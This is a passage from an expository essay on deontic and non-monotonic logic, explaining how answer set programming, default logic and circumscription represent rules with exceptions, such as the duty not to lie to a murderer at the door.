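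### Conditional obligations

All of the repairs so far use the conditional →, which is part of the problem. Whenever p → q is true, (p ∧ c) → q is also true for any c, an inference logicians call strengthening the antecedent. A rule against lying that states no exceptions therefore also applies to lies told to murderers.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a conditional without this property. O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case if p is. Logicians rank possible worlds from better to worse and count O(q/p) as true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Bengt Hansson proposed such a logic in 1969, mainly to describe what one ought to do after violating another obligation.

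Let t mean that you tell the truth and m that a murderer is asking. You can now accept both O(t), which means that you ought to tell the truth in general, and O(¬t/m), which means that you ought not to if a murderer is asking. Both are true if worlds are ranked so that the best ones contain no murderers and no lies, and the best ones with a murderer at the door are ones in which you lie to him. Unlike with the arrow, you don't need to write the exception into the general rule to avoid a contradiction.

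This lacks nearly everything else one wants from a general rule. For example, O(t) no longer implies that you ought to tell the truth on Tuesdays, because in some rankings none of the best worlds includes a Tuesday, and the best worlds that do are full of lies. These rankings are as silly as the model in which a lie was abnormal for no reason, but the premises don't rule them out either.

Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the strengthening problem, and illustrates it with John Horty's example about table manners:

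- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If you are having asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

If you had heard only the first rule, you would assume it covered asparagus. Once you hear the third, you no longer think so, but you still think you should put your napkin on your lap when you have asparagus. We therefore want to strengthen antecedents as far as possible, and stop where an exception begins. Without any strengthening, rules would be useless as guides, because we always act in circumstances more specific than the ones the rule mentions. According to Maranhão, the logician Carlos Alchourrón similarly complained that in Hansson's system, one can't derive that courts ought to punish adult murderers from the rules that they ought to punish murderers and ought not to punish minors.

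Although the conditional in this logic is sensitive to exceptions, consequence between statements about obligation is still monotonic. If the first rule alone implied that you shouldn't eat asparagus with your fingers, adding the third rule couldn't remove that conclusion. So we can't add a principle to this logic that allows strengthening unless some other rule provides an exception.

One must also derive an actual duty to lie from O(¬t/m) and the fact that a murderer is asking. Alchourrón argued that a rule that tolerates exceptions can't always allow this step. If "given p, you ought to do q" always gave you a duty to do q once p was true, it would imply p → Oq, which implies (p ∧ c) → Oq for every c, so no further fact could cancel the duty. Alchourrón (1996), in *Detachment and defeasibility in deontic logic*, therefore distinguished indefeasible conditional duties, for which it is valid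 both to infer the duty once p is true and to add conditions to p, from defeasible ones, for which neither inference is valid. This seems right, but it means that someone with only defeasible rules can't classically deduce what to do from them.

Under the best-worlds interpretation, the two rules about fingers also wrongly imply that you ought not to have asparagus. In the very best worlds, nobody eats with their fingers. If one of these worlds contained asparagus, it would also be among the best asparagus worlds, because no world is better. But you eat with your fingers in all the best asparagus worlds, so none of the very best worlds contains asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It is easy to miss in the case of the murderer, since it does seem true that there ought not to be a murderer at the door. But by the same reasoning, if lying is wrong in general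 and you ought to bluff when you play poker, then you ought not to play poker.

Parent's solution adds a second ranking, of how normal each world is, and makes two further changes. First, a world doesn't count as violating a general obligation if a more specific one overrides it there, so eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating soup with a spoon. Second, an obligation is judged by comparing only the most normal worlds that fulfill it with the most normal worlds that violate it. If we add that people don't normally have asparagus, the napkin rule extends to asparagus. The rule against fingers doesn't, although it still holds in general, and there is no duty to avoid asparagus. Parent gets these right answers by making consequence non-monotonic, which means that it depends on the whole set of rules written down and that adding a rule can remove a conclusion.

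Some logicians prefer to keep consequence monotonic and treat each acceptable strengthening as an argument with an unstated premise, typically a permission. For example, if any two worlds are comparable and having asparagus is permissible, the napkin rule does extend to asparagus. But on the simple best-worlds interpretation, the two rules about fingers imply that having asparagus isn't permissible.

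### Israel's objection

One could reply that these problems are not a flaw in logic. *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (Israel, 1980) blames the development of non-monotonic logics on "a confusion of proof-theoretic with epistemological issues", that is, on confusing what one can derive from a set of premises with what one should believe.

His main example was modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q. *Real Rules of Inference* (Loui, 1986) quotes him as saying that believing q whenever you believe both premises would be "one lousy policy", because you might have overwhelmingly good reasons to reject q. You could give up one of the premises instead. Classical logic only rules out both premises being true while q is false. On this view, you believed that every lie is wrong, found out what that implied about the murderer, and stopped believing that every lie is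 wrong. Your inferences were non-monotonic even though the logic stayed the same.

Loui, who is sympathetic, shows how far sensible beliefs can depart from deductive logic. Suppose you believe anything that is more than 99% likely, and consider a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. You believe of each ticket that it will lose, but you also believe that one will win. These beliefs are inconsistent, though each is reasonable. Similarly, you might presume of each of a thousand lies that it was wrong, while feeling sure that a few weren't. Perlis develops an idea of Israel's into an argument that default reasoning leads to inconsistent beliefs, and concludes that dealing with inconsistency is central to common sense.

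The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Israel that non-monotonic consequence has uses besides telling people what to believe, such as explaining events, interpreting stories and planning. The planning case seems fairly strong. You can work out today what you should say if a murderer comes to the door tomorrow. Supposing that he comes removes the conclusion that you should answer truthfully, even though you haven't learned anything or changed your mind. Israel also objected that non-monotonic logics, unlike first-order logic, usually have no mechanical procedure that eventually finds every consequence of a finite theory. That is true, but it is also true of second-order logic, which people generally accept as logic.

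Israel's distinction is still a good one, and the dispute is partly about what counts as "logic". That dispute matters less to a programmer. If withdrawing a verdict is a change of belief, the program still needs an exact account of which beliefs to drop and when, and classical logic doesn't provide one.

Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, defends a position close to Israel's. In his example, Sarah dislikes crowds and wants to go to the mall. It is ten on a Wednesday morning, so she concludes that the mall won't be crowded. Then she remembers that it is discount day for seniors and concludes that it will be crowded. Then she remembers that the health department has just told seniors to avoid crowds because of a flu epidemic, and she returns to her first conclusion. Morgan thinks Sarah is changing her mental model of the world and applying standard logic to each version.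 In his view, the principles that guide these changes are empirical rules of thumb, which should be tested like other scientific generalizations.

Morgan also offers four proofs that a rational non-monotonic logic is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they all depend on a principle that such a logic ought to reject: if adding p to your premises supports q, then your premises alone support "if p, then normally q". Suppose you know that a murderer is asking, and that lying to murderers is normally all right. Adding the premise that you lied supports the conclusion that what you did was all right, but it doesn't follow that lies are normally all right.

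Morgan's other claim, that default assumptions have empirical content, is more convincing. Presuming that a lie saves nobody's life is sensible in most places because very few lies save anyone. The presumption would have been less reliable in occupied France, where more lies did save lives.

### Alchourrón's objection

Alchourrón helped create the AGM model, an influential theory of how to revise a set of beliefs or legal norms when something new conflicts with it. In 1993 he wrote that "there is no need for a logic of defeasible norms". He thought people who disagreed were conflating an ordinary notion of consequence with a change in the premises.

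Maranhão explains this with the rules about murderers and minors. Suppose John, a ten-year-old boy, kills his parents. The rules imply both that the court ought to punish him and that it ought not to. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen thought one could keep both rules as they are, because they conflict only in this unusual case and work well in all others. Alchourrón thought rules that contradict each other about John can't guide anyone in his case. A judge who lets him off has decided that the rule about minors matters more, and has replaced the first rule with "courts ought to punish murderers who are not minors". The verdict then follows by classical logic.

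Next suppose an adult kills in self-defense. The revised rules imply that the court ought to punish him, so a judge who disagrees has to revise them again. Alchourrón wanted judges to make these revisions openly. He thought that describing the law and changing it are different activities, and that a judge who claims to be reasoning from the existing rules to an exception may be hiding a choice about values. A non-monotonic consequence relation would hide the choice in the same way.

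Alchourrón's position is strange because his own formal work showed that the two approaches can give the same results. One can state a rule about birds as "birds that are not penguins fly" and use classical logic, or as "birds fly" with a mechanism that assumes the bird isn't a penguin and removes that assumption if necessary. David Makinson, another creator of the AGM model, generalized the connection. In his version, a reasoner has a stock of background assumptions, such as "this lie saves nobody", adds as many of them to the premises as consistency allows, and draws conclusions classically. If the reasoner learns that the lie saved someone, the assumption drops out and so does the verdict. Each step is classical, but the relation between premises and conclusions is non-monotonic. Makinson said he could never persuade Alchourrón to trust it.

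The legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik objected that the AGM model can't account for the weighing of reasons typical of legal argument. It is also unclear how a program could follow Alchourrón's advice. There may be no judge to revise the rules when a new case arrives, and a program that revises them itself needs a policy for doing so. Alchourrón's worry about hidden choices still applies to such a program, because whoever writes "lies are wrong unless they save a life" has made a moral decision, even if the result is called a default.

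### Putting the reasons into the plan

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, avoid the problem in a different way, by not starting from rules like "lying is wrong" at all. They start from an "action plan", which contains both what an agent will do and the agent's reasons for doing it. For instance, someone steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with taking it. They write this as

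C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where C₁ and C₂ are the reasons, A is the theft, and ⇒ₐ means that the agent a regards the reasons as justifying the act.

They then test the plan. One of their tests, which descends from Kant, asks whether the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while the agent's own reasons still applied. They write it in quantified modal logic, which adds operators for possibility and the like to first-order logic. With C for all the agent's reasons together, P for "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ for "a can rationally believe that", a plan passes if this is true:

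◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The theft fails because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would install security, and the thief could no longer get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren merely to arrive sooner probably fails too, since if every ambulance did that on every trip, other drivers would start to ignore sirens. Whether they would is an empirical question, which Kim and colleagues want to answer using machine learning and evidence about people's behavior.

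This approach handles some exceptions neatly. A rule against using sirens doesn't need an exception for emergencies, because a driver who uses the siren only for emergencies has a different plan. The lie to the murderer is less clear. Your reasons are that a murderer is asking where your friend is and that a lie would mislead him. If everyone with those reasons lied, murderers might stop believing the answers, and then your lie wouldn't mislead him. The lie might pass if your reasons also included that he doesn't realize you know he is a murderer. The result therefore depends heavily on which reasons go into the plan. Kim and colleagues say these should be the most general conditions that the agent thinks justify the act.

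In another example from Kim and colleagues, a man plans to cross the street to catch a bus, provided that no cars are coming. A car is coming, he doesn't see it, and a passer-by pulls him back. Kim and colleagues hold that one shouldn't adopt a plan that conflicts with someone else's ethical plan. They find no conflict here, because the man's plan applies only when no cars are coming and the passer-by's plan applies only when one is. But this result depends on the man's plan already including the exception about cars. If he had planned simply to cross the street to the bus stop, the passer-by would have violated his autonomy under their test. Most people who cross a street don't list the things that would make them stop, and it would be odd if the passer-by's innocence depended on whether the man had done so.

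Kim and colleagues say that they use logical notation only to state their principles precisely, and that they don't define a deductive system or a formal semantics. Their notation does make the principles precise, but it doesn't supply the missing conditions of a plan or the evidence that a test is true or false.

Premise 2 is therefore correct only in a limited sense. First-order logic can state a complete list of exceptions, but it doesn't let us infer that none applies just because we have no information that one does.

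## How answer set programming draws and withdraws conclusions

Answer set programming has a sign, `not`, for the inference that first-order logic lacks. A rule against lying can use it like this:

```
wrong :- lie, not exception.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". So the act is wrong if it is a lie and there is no way to derive that it is an exception. Programmers call `wrong` the head of the rule and the rest its body. The general form is

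A₀ :- A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ.

where each A is an atom, a simple statement such as `lie` or `wrong`. A rule without a body, such as `lie.`, is a fact. The sign `not` stands for default negation, which means that `not exception` is true when the rules give no way to derive `exception`.

This explanation is circular because what you can derive depends on which `not` conditions are true, and those depend on what you can derive. For lying, you can avoid the circle by working out whether there is an exception before you ask whether the lie is wrong. Some rules don't allow this. In many two-player games, a position is winning if you can move from it to one that isn't winning for your opponent, so whether one position is winning depends on whether others aren't. Lifschitz writes in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* that an approach from 1986 could handle negation only in programs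 without this kind of circle.

### The definition of an answer set

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), dealt with the circle by guessing the whole answer and then checking it. Take a program Π and guess a set M of atoms. Then simplify the program in two steps:

1. Delete every rule that has `not B` in its body for some atom B in M.
2. Delete all the `not` conditions that are left in the other rules.

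The result is the reduct of Π relative to M, written Πᴹ. It contains no `not`, so its consequences are easy to work out. We start with the facts, add the head of any rule whose body we already have, and continue until nothing new appears. If this produces exactly M, then M is an answer set of Π, also called a stable model.

M represents a set of beliefs. If you believe B, you can't use a rule that requires `not B`. If you don't believe B, the condition `not B` is met and you can drop it from the rule. Gelfond and Lifschitz consider you rational if the simplified rules yield exactly the beliefs you started with. Other researchers independently arrived at similar definitions. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that one of them, the philosopher Kit Fine, called these sets "felicitous models".

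Here is a complete program about a lie:

```
lie.
wrong :- lie, not exception.
exception :- saves_innocent.
```

The program has four atoms, so there are sixteen sets to check. Its only `not` is in front of `exception`, so the reduct depends only on whether M contains `exception`.

Eight of the sets don't contain it. For all of them, the reduct is

```
lie.
wrong :- lie.
exception :- saves_innocent.
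```

From this we derive `lie` and then `wrong`. We can't derive `exception`, because nothing lets us derive `saves_innocent`. The result is {lie, wrong}, which is one of the eight sets, so it is an answer set. The other seven differ from this result, so they are not answer sets.

For the eight sets that contain `exception`, we delete the rule about wrongness, which leaves

```
lie.
exception :- saves_innocent.
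```

This gives {lie}. The eight sets all contain `exception`, so none of them equals {lie}, and they all fail too. The program therefore has one answer set, {lie, wrong}, which means that somebody lied and, since nothing suggests an exception, the lie was wrong.

Now we learn who was at the door, and add one fact:

```
saves_innocent.
```

The same two groups of sets need checking. If M doesn't contain `exception`, the reduct keeps the rule `wrong :- lie` and gives {lie, wrong, saves_innocent, exception}. That set contains `exception`, so it doesn't equal any M in this group. If M does contain `exception`, the reduct omits that rule and gives {lie, saves_innocent, exception}. This set is in the second group, so it is the only answer set of the new program.

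The atom `wrong` is no longer in the answer set, although the rules haven't changed. This program derives that an ordinary lie is wrong without the extra premise that the first-order version with "abnormal" needed, even though the two have almost the same sentences.

Default negation lets a program withdraw conclusions. If a program has no `not`, its reduct is always the program itself, and adding rules or facts never removes an atom that was already derived.

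The new answer set doesn't contain `wrong`, but nothing in it means the lie was all right either. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added a second negation, called strong negation, because the older language could not directly represent incomplete information. An answer set contains `-wrong` only if some rule or fact establishes it, so it can contain `wrong`, `-wrong` or neither. The definition of an answer set hardly changes, since a simple preprocessor can treat `-wrong` as one more atom and forbid any set that contains both it and `wrong`. It is harder to decide which negation a moral rule should use.

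### Programs with several answer sets, or none

Suppose you have to answer the murderer, and so far no rule favors either answer:

```
tell_truth :- not lie.
lie :- not tell_truth.
```

If we guess {lie}, we delete the first rule, the second becomes the fact `lie`, and we derive {lie} again, so {lie} is an answer set. By the same reasoning, {tell_truth} is also an answer set. The empty set isn't one, because both rules become facts and we derive both atoms. The set with both atoms isn't one either, because we delete both rules and derive nothing.

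In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz considered a program like this outside the scope of their semantics, because they wanted every program to have a single intended model that would give each query a definite yes or no. Their example uses the rule about winning positions. If the only legal move is from position 1 to position 2, the program has one stable model, in which position 1 is winning. If you add a move back from 2 to 1, the program has two stable models, each with a different winning position, and Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to choose between them.

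Later researchers based a programming method on this apparent defect, that a program can have several answer sets or none. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2026) uses answer sets to represent the solutions to a problem, so a problem with several solutions should have several answer sets, and a problem with no solution should have none.

The simplest program without an answer set is

```
p :- not p.
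```

If M is empty, the rule becomes the fact `p`, so we get {p} instead of the empty set. If M is {p}, we delete the rule and get the empty set instead of {p}. This happens because the only ground for believing p is that p is not believed.

This looks useless, but it is how constraints work. A constraint is a rule without a head, and it rules out every answer set in which its body holds. Here is a program that chooses an answer for the murderer:

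```
murderer_asks.
tell_truth :- not lie.
lie :- not tell_truth.
friend_dies :- murderer_asks, tell_truth.
:- friend_dies.
```

Without the last line, the answer sets are {murderer_asks, tell_truth, friend_dies} and {murderer_asks, lie}. The constraint removes the first and leaves the lie. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, explain that a constraint is shorthand for a rule that loops through its own negation, in this case

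```
bad :- friend_dies, not bad.
```

If your friend dies, this rule acts like `p :- not p`, so no answer set is possible. If your friend survives, the rule has no effect because its body is false.

A constraint can reject an answer set but can't support anything in one. Consider a program that consists only of `:- not lie.` The constraint rejects every set without `lie`, but no rule allows us to derive `lie`, so there is no answer set at all. This is different from the fact `lie.`, which would give us {lie}. In the longer program above, the constraint leads to a lie only because another rule already offered lying as an option. (There are also weak constraints, which a solver may break at a cost.)

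When a program has several answer sets, one has to decide what counts as its conclusions. A cautious reasoner accepts only what is in all of them. Without the constraint, such a reasoner would conclude only that a murderer is asking. Someone who has to act could instead pick one answer set and follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual interpretation of default logic, an ancestor of ASP, as "credulous" because a reasoner may adopt any one of the acceptable sets of beliefs even if another contradicts it.

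### Support and minimality

One might think that an answer set is just a smallest set of atoms that makes all the rules true. That is correct for programs without `not`, but not in general. Take the one-rule program

```
p :- not q.
```

As a classical formula, this rule is ¬q → p, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. The minimal sets that make it true are {p} and {q}, but only {p} is an answer set. If we guess {q}, we delete the rule, and the empty program that remains does not derive q.

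The classical formula does not preserve the direction of the rule. It is equivalent to ¬p → q, which would let us infer q from the falsity of p. We cannot draw this inference from the program, because none of its rules has q as its head.

The same thing happens with the lie. The sets {lie, wrong} and {lie, exception} are both minimal among those that make the three rules true, but in the second the lie is an exception for no reason. Almost the same interpretation kept us from concluding in first-order logic that the lie about the debt was wrong. Here, the second set is not an answer set because `exception` cannot be derived from the reduct. Lifschitz calls such models "bad" because they match neither the intended meaning of the program nor the behavior of Prolog, an older logic programming language.

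Every answer set is still minimal. To prove this, let M be an answer set, and suppose that some subset N of M also makes all the original rules true. Each rule in the reduct comes from an original rule whose negated atoms are all outside M. Those atoms are also outside N, so the `not` conditions are true in N. Since N makes the original rule true, it must also make the simplified rule true. N therefore makes every rule in the reduct true. But M is the smallest such set, so N = M.

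### Two ancestors: default logic and circumscription

The closest relative of answer set programming is default logic, which Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, introduced as a theory of beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default has a prerequisite F, justifications G₁ to Gₙ and a conclusion H:

F : MG₁, …, MGₙ / H

Reiter read M as "it is consistent to assume". Someone who accepts F may therefore conclude H, as long as each justification is consistent with everything else they believe, including what they believe because of defaults. This is circular in the same way as `not`, and Reiter also solved it by looking for sets of beliefs that reproduce themselves, which he called extensions. The rule against lying becomes

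Lie(x) : M¬Exception(x) / Wrong(x)

In 1987, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux proposed reading the rules of logic programs as defaults of this kind. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) likewise noted that programs with both kinds of negation are a special case of Reiter's default theories.

Default logic has a strange feature that ASP shares. Suppose you visit your aunt on Sundays unless you phone her. If you visit her, you have been in touch. If you have been in touch and didn't visit, you must have phoned:

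```
visited :- not phoned.
in_touch :- visited.
phoned :- in_touch, not visited.
```

The only answer set is {visited, in_touch}. Adding `in_touch.` as a fact makes {phoned, in_touch} an answer set too, even though the program already implied `in_touch`. A cautious reasoner can then no longer conclude that you visited. The visit was originally the only evidence that you had been in touch, but the added fact is independent evidence and is equally compatible with a phone call. This behavior is reasonable in a way, but it means that programmers can't save time by storing a program's conclusions as new facts and assuming that everything else will stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a consequence relation ought to let people reuse their conclusions, and default logic fails this test.

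Default logic also has trouble with reasoning by cases, which ASP can avoid. In the Encyclopedia's example, you know that Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and that both are normally pacifists. Default logic doesn't let you conclude that Smith is a pacifist, because you believe neither prerequisite, only that one of them is true. In ASP, one can write

```
amish | quaker.
pacifist :- amish, not exception.
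pacifist :- quaker, not exception.
```

where the first line means that at least one of the two atoms holds. The program has two answer sets, one for each religion, and `pacifist` is in both. Rules with such an "or" in the head are called disjunctive. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use them to make the solver consider both that an action is obligatory and that it isn't.

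The other ancestor is circumscription, John McCarthy's method of keeping only the models with the least abnormality. *Circumscription* describes it as a formal version of jumping to the conclusion that the only things with a property are the ones you can determine to have it. His later *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) relied mostly on minimizing the abnormality of various aspects of things. The user must choose which predicates to minimize and which may vary. For the rule against lying, we minimize exceptions and let wrongness vary. If we minimized both together, we would keep the bad model in which the lie is an exception for no reason. A programmer who writes `wrong :- lie, not exception` makes this choice by putting `not` in front of `exception`.

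Circumscription can define answer sets with one extra step, which Lifschitz takes from work by Fangzhen Lin. The method replaces each negated atom with a copy, so that `p :- not q` becomes ¬q′ → p. It then minimizes p and q while holding the copy fixed. If q′ is false, p must be true and q is false. If q′ is true, nothing forces either atom to be true, so both are false. Finally, the method requires the copy to agree with the original. This rules out the second case, where q′ is true but q is false, and leaves the answer set {p}. Guessing a value for q′ and then requiring it to match q plays the same role as guessing M and then comparing it with what the reduct gives.

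### Translating a program into classical logic

Default negation seems to take us well outside classical logic, but we can translate any finite program without variables into a classical formula that has the answer sets as its models. The starting point is what Keith Clark in 1978 called the program's completion. For each atom, collect all the rules that have it as their head, and replace "if" with "if and only if at least one of these bodies is true". An atom with no rules is false. For the original program about the lie, the completion is:

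- lie ↔ true
- wrong ↔ lie ∧ ¬exception
- exception ↔ saves_innocent
- saves_innocent ↔ false

These formulas are ordinary propositional logic, with `not` replaced by ¬. Their only model makes `lie` and `wrong` true and the other two atoms false, which matches the answer set.

If we add the fact `saves_innocent.` to the program, the last line changes to "saves_innocent ↔ true", which makes `exception` true and `wrong` false. This replaces a premise of the classical theory with its opposite, rather than adding a premise. Similarly, a new rule about surprise parties would change the third line to "exception ↔ saves_innocent ∨ surprise_party", which doesn't imply the old third line. The inference from the completion to `wrong` was valid and monotonic. The step from the program to the completion is non-monotonic, because adding to a program doesn't always strengthen its completion.

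The translation generates such closing sentences automatically and updates them whenever the program changes, whereas in first-order logic someone had to write and delete them by hand.

This partly supports Alchourrón, because each verdict follows by classical logic from a changed set of premises. But the translation also specifies how to change the premises, so a program can do so without a judge.

 

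### Loops that support themselves

The completion sometimes has too many models. Suppose someone adds two rules to the program about the lie, meaning that an excused act is an exception and that an exception is excused:

```
exception :- excused.
excused :- exception.
```

The completion now contains "exception ↔ saves_innocent ∨ excused" and "excused ↔ exception". It has a model in which the lie is an exception because it is excused, and excused because it is an exception. This model is not an answer set, because the program's reduct with respect to it gives only {lie}. Deriving either "exception" or "excused" would require already having the other.

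Lin and Zhao (2004), in *ASSAT*, found a general repair. A loop is a set of atoms that depend on one another through the parts of rules without `not`, like `exception` and `excused` here. For each loop, one adds a loop formula, which means that if any atom in the loop is true, then some rule must support the loop from outside. In the example, the only outside support is that the lie saved someone:

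exception ∨ excused → saves_innocent

Since `saves_innocent` is false, both atoms must be false, and {lie, wrong} is the only model left. Lin and Zhao showed that the completion together with all the loop formulas has exactly one model for each answer set, but a program can have exponentially many loops.

Many programs don't need loop formulas. François Fages proved that the completion is enough if we can number the atoms so that the head of every rule has a higher number than any atom in its body without a `not` before it. Such programs are called "tight". The original program about the lie is tight, with 0 for `lie` and `saves_innocent` and 1 for `exception` and `wrong`. With the two new rules it isn't, because `exception` and `excused` would each need a higher number than the other.

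Babovich, Erdem and Lifschitz, in *Fages' Theorem and Answer Set Programming*, extended the theorem to some programs that aren't tight. They also describe how the completion gives wrong answers to a natural problem, finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. No such route exists in a network made of two separate loops, but the completion has a model in which the points of the second loop count as reachable because each is reachable from itself.

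### How solvers work

Most solvers work in two stages, grounding and search. Grounding removes the variables. A realistic program would use

```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not exception(X).
```

where X stands for any act. If the program mentions three acts, the grounder replaces this rule with three rules, one for each act. This relies on two assumptions that first-order logic doesn't make, namely that different names stand for different things and that the only things under discussion are the ones with names.

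Grounding can produce very large programs. A rule with three variables has a million instances in a program with a hundred named objects, although good grounders leave out instances that could never apply. For a planning problem with nineteen blocks, Babovich and colleagues' grounder took 16 seconds to produce 191,621 rules with 13,422 atoms.

The search stage looks for answer sets of the ground program. Checking every set, as we did for the lie, is infeasible with thousands of atoms, so a solver guesses that some atom is true or false, works out what this forces for other atoms, and goes back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the combination of guesses that caused each contradiction so they don't repeat it.

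These techniques come from programs for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to find values that make a propositional formula true. Since the completion is such a formula, a SAT solver can sometimes do the search. Babovich and colleagues compared the SAT solver SATO with smodels, the answer set solver that Ganascia later used for his theories of lying. On their largest planning problem, SATO took about 7 seconds to search and smodels about 101. These times exclude grounding and constructing the completion, and this preparation took longer for SATO than for smodels. Both solvers are now old.

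*ASSAT*, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, handles loops by adding loop formulas only as needed. It runs a SAT solver on the program's completion and checks whether the resulting model is an answer set. If not, it finds loops whose formulas the model violates, adds those formulas and tries again. This avoids writing out exponentially many formulas at the start, though in a bad case it may still have to add a great many.

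Probably the best-known current solver is clingo, from the University of Potsdam, which combines a grounder with a search program called clasp. DLV2, from the University of Calabria, continues an older system designed for disjunctive rules. Unlike both, s(CASP), the solver Gupta and colleagues use, reasons without grounding the program. It starts from a query, such as whether a certain lie was wrong, and reasons backward through the rules that could support an answer.

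### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ground program without disjunction has an answer set is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because a computer can check a proposed answer set quickly, by forming the reduct and deriving its consequences. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because one can write any SAT problem as a program. For each variable a, two rules give the solver a free choice:

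```
a :- not not_a.
not_a :- not a.
```

(`not_a` is just the name of another atom.) Each condition in the SAT problem then becomes a constraint. For example, "a or b" becomes `:- not a, not b.` The answer sets are exactly the solutions of the SAT problem.

With disjunctive rules, the problem moves one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, to the class Σ₂ᴾ, because checking a proposed answer set is no longer easy. A reduct with "or" in its rule heads can have several minimal models, so the check requires a separate search to show that no smaller set also satisfies the reduct. A programmer who only wants to offer a choice between two options can usually avoid this added complexity by using a pair of rules with `not` instead.

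NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases. Nobody yet knows whether all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question. Programs that compare a few moral theories are tiny by the standards of modern solvers, so the question is unlikely to matter for them. It could matter more for a machine that has to compare many possible plans, each affecting many people, before it acts.

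Israel's complaint that non-monotonic logics usually have no mechanical procedure for finding their consequences also doesn't apply to finite ground programs. There are only finitely many sets to check, so a solver can always finish in principle. In first-order logic, a search for a proof may go on forever when the conclusion doesn't follow. But the comparison is a little unfair, because first-order logic can describe infinitely many objects and objects that nobody has named.

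## Writing an exception: what a program may infer from missing information

Suppose you come to a railroad crossing, and you should cross if no train is coming. The example is John McCarthy's, and Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, use it to compare the two negations that a program can contain. With default negation, the instruction is

```
cross :- not train.
```

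With strong negation, it is

```
cross :- -train.
```

The first rule lets you cross if you can't derive that a train is coming, while the second lets you cross only if you can derive that no train is coming. Both forbid crossing if you know a train is coming and allow it if you know none is. If you don't know either way, only the first lets you cross. Eiter and colleagues prefer the second because a train could be coming without your knowing it.

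Real safety instructions take the second form. Operation Lifesaver, an American rail safety organization, tells school bus drivers to go "when certain that no train is approaching on any track". Its *Safety tips school bus drivers* tells them to become certain by stopping between 15 and 50 feet from the nearest rail, opening the door and the driver's window, and looking and listening in both directions. Similarly, `-train` is true in a program only if a fact or rule establishes it.

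The 1988 language had only default negation, so it couldn't express the second rule. Lierler (2024) explains in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* that someone whose beliefs are an answer set of such a program takes every atom outside the set to be false, and so can't be unsure about the train.

### One exception, written three ways

Suppose the only exception to the rule against lying is that a lie may save an innocent person. In the first version of the rule, the exception counts only if we can prove it:

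```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not saves(X).
-wrong(X) :- lie(X), not wrong(X).
```

The second line means that a lie is not wrong if we can't derive that it is. In the next version, the rule applies only if we can disprove the exception:

```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), -saves(X).
-wrong(X) :- lie(X), not wrong(X).
```

The last version withholds a verdict until we know whether the exception holds. It uses a device from Chitta Baral and Michael Gelfond, which Kahl, in *Representing Defaults*, calls the cancellation axiom:

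```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), not ab(d_lie(X)).
ab(d_lie(X)) :- lie(X), not -saves(X).
-wrong(X) :- lie(X), saves(X).
```

Here `d_lie(X)` names the rule against lying as applied to X, and `ab(d_lie(X))` means that the rule doesn't apply to X. The middle line, the cancellation axiom, switches the rule off whenever X might save someone, meaning that we can't derive that X doesn't.

The versions give these verdicts on a lie:

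| How the exception works | Known to save someone | Known to save nobody | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the rule only if proved | not wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Must be disproved before the rule applies | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Verdict withheld while undecided | not wrong | wrong | no verdict |

The last two versions classify exactly the same lies as wrong. They differ only in whether they classify a lie as acceptable when little is known about it. This difference is easy to lose. If someone later adds the rule `permitted(X) :- lie(X), not wrong(X)`, the program will classify as permitted every lie it had left undecided.

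The columns describe what the program's information supports, which may differ from what is true. In *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, Valaris (2020) describes Zahra, who hears a fire alarm in her hotel room. It would be irrational for her to take the elevator, because she believes elevators are unsafe in a fire, but this time the elevator is the safest way out. Similarly, the first version will derive that a lie was wrong if it saved a life but nobody who entered the facts knew that. On Ross's view, the lie was never wrong all things considered.

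### Which version suits which harms

The choice depends on how likely the exception is and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the exception holds when you have no information about it. Let H be the harm of ignoring an exception that does hold, and h the harm of allowing for one that doesn't. Then it is better to presume that there is no exception if

pH < (1 − p)h.

At the crossing, the exception is a train. If a train is coming one time in a thousand, and being hit is a million times worse than waiting, then the expected harm of crossing, pH, is 1,000 times h, the harm of waiting, so the program shouldn't presume that the track is clear. But few lies are about surprise parties, and a program does little harm if it mistakenly judges one to be wrong, so the first version is fine for that exception.

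The second version suits accusations. If a program reports employees for dishonesty, and reporting an innocent person is much worse than missing a liar, it should report someone only after ruling out the excuses. The third version is best when waiting to find out does little harm. It is little use with a murderer at the door, because he will take silence as an answer.

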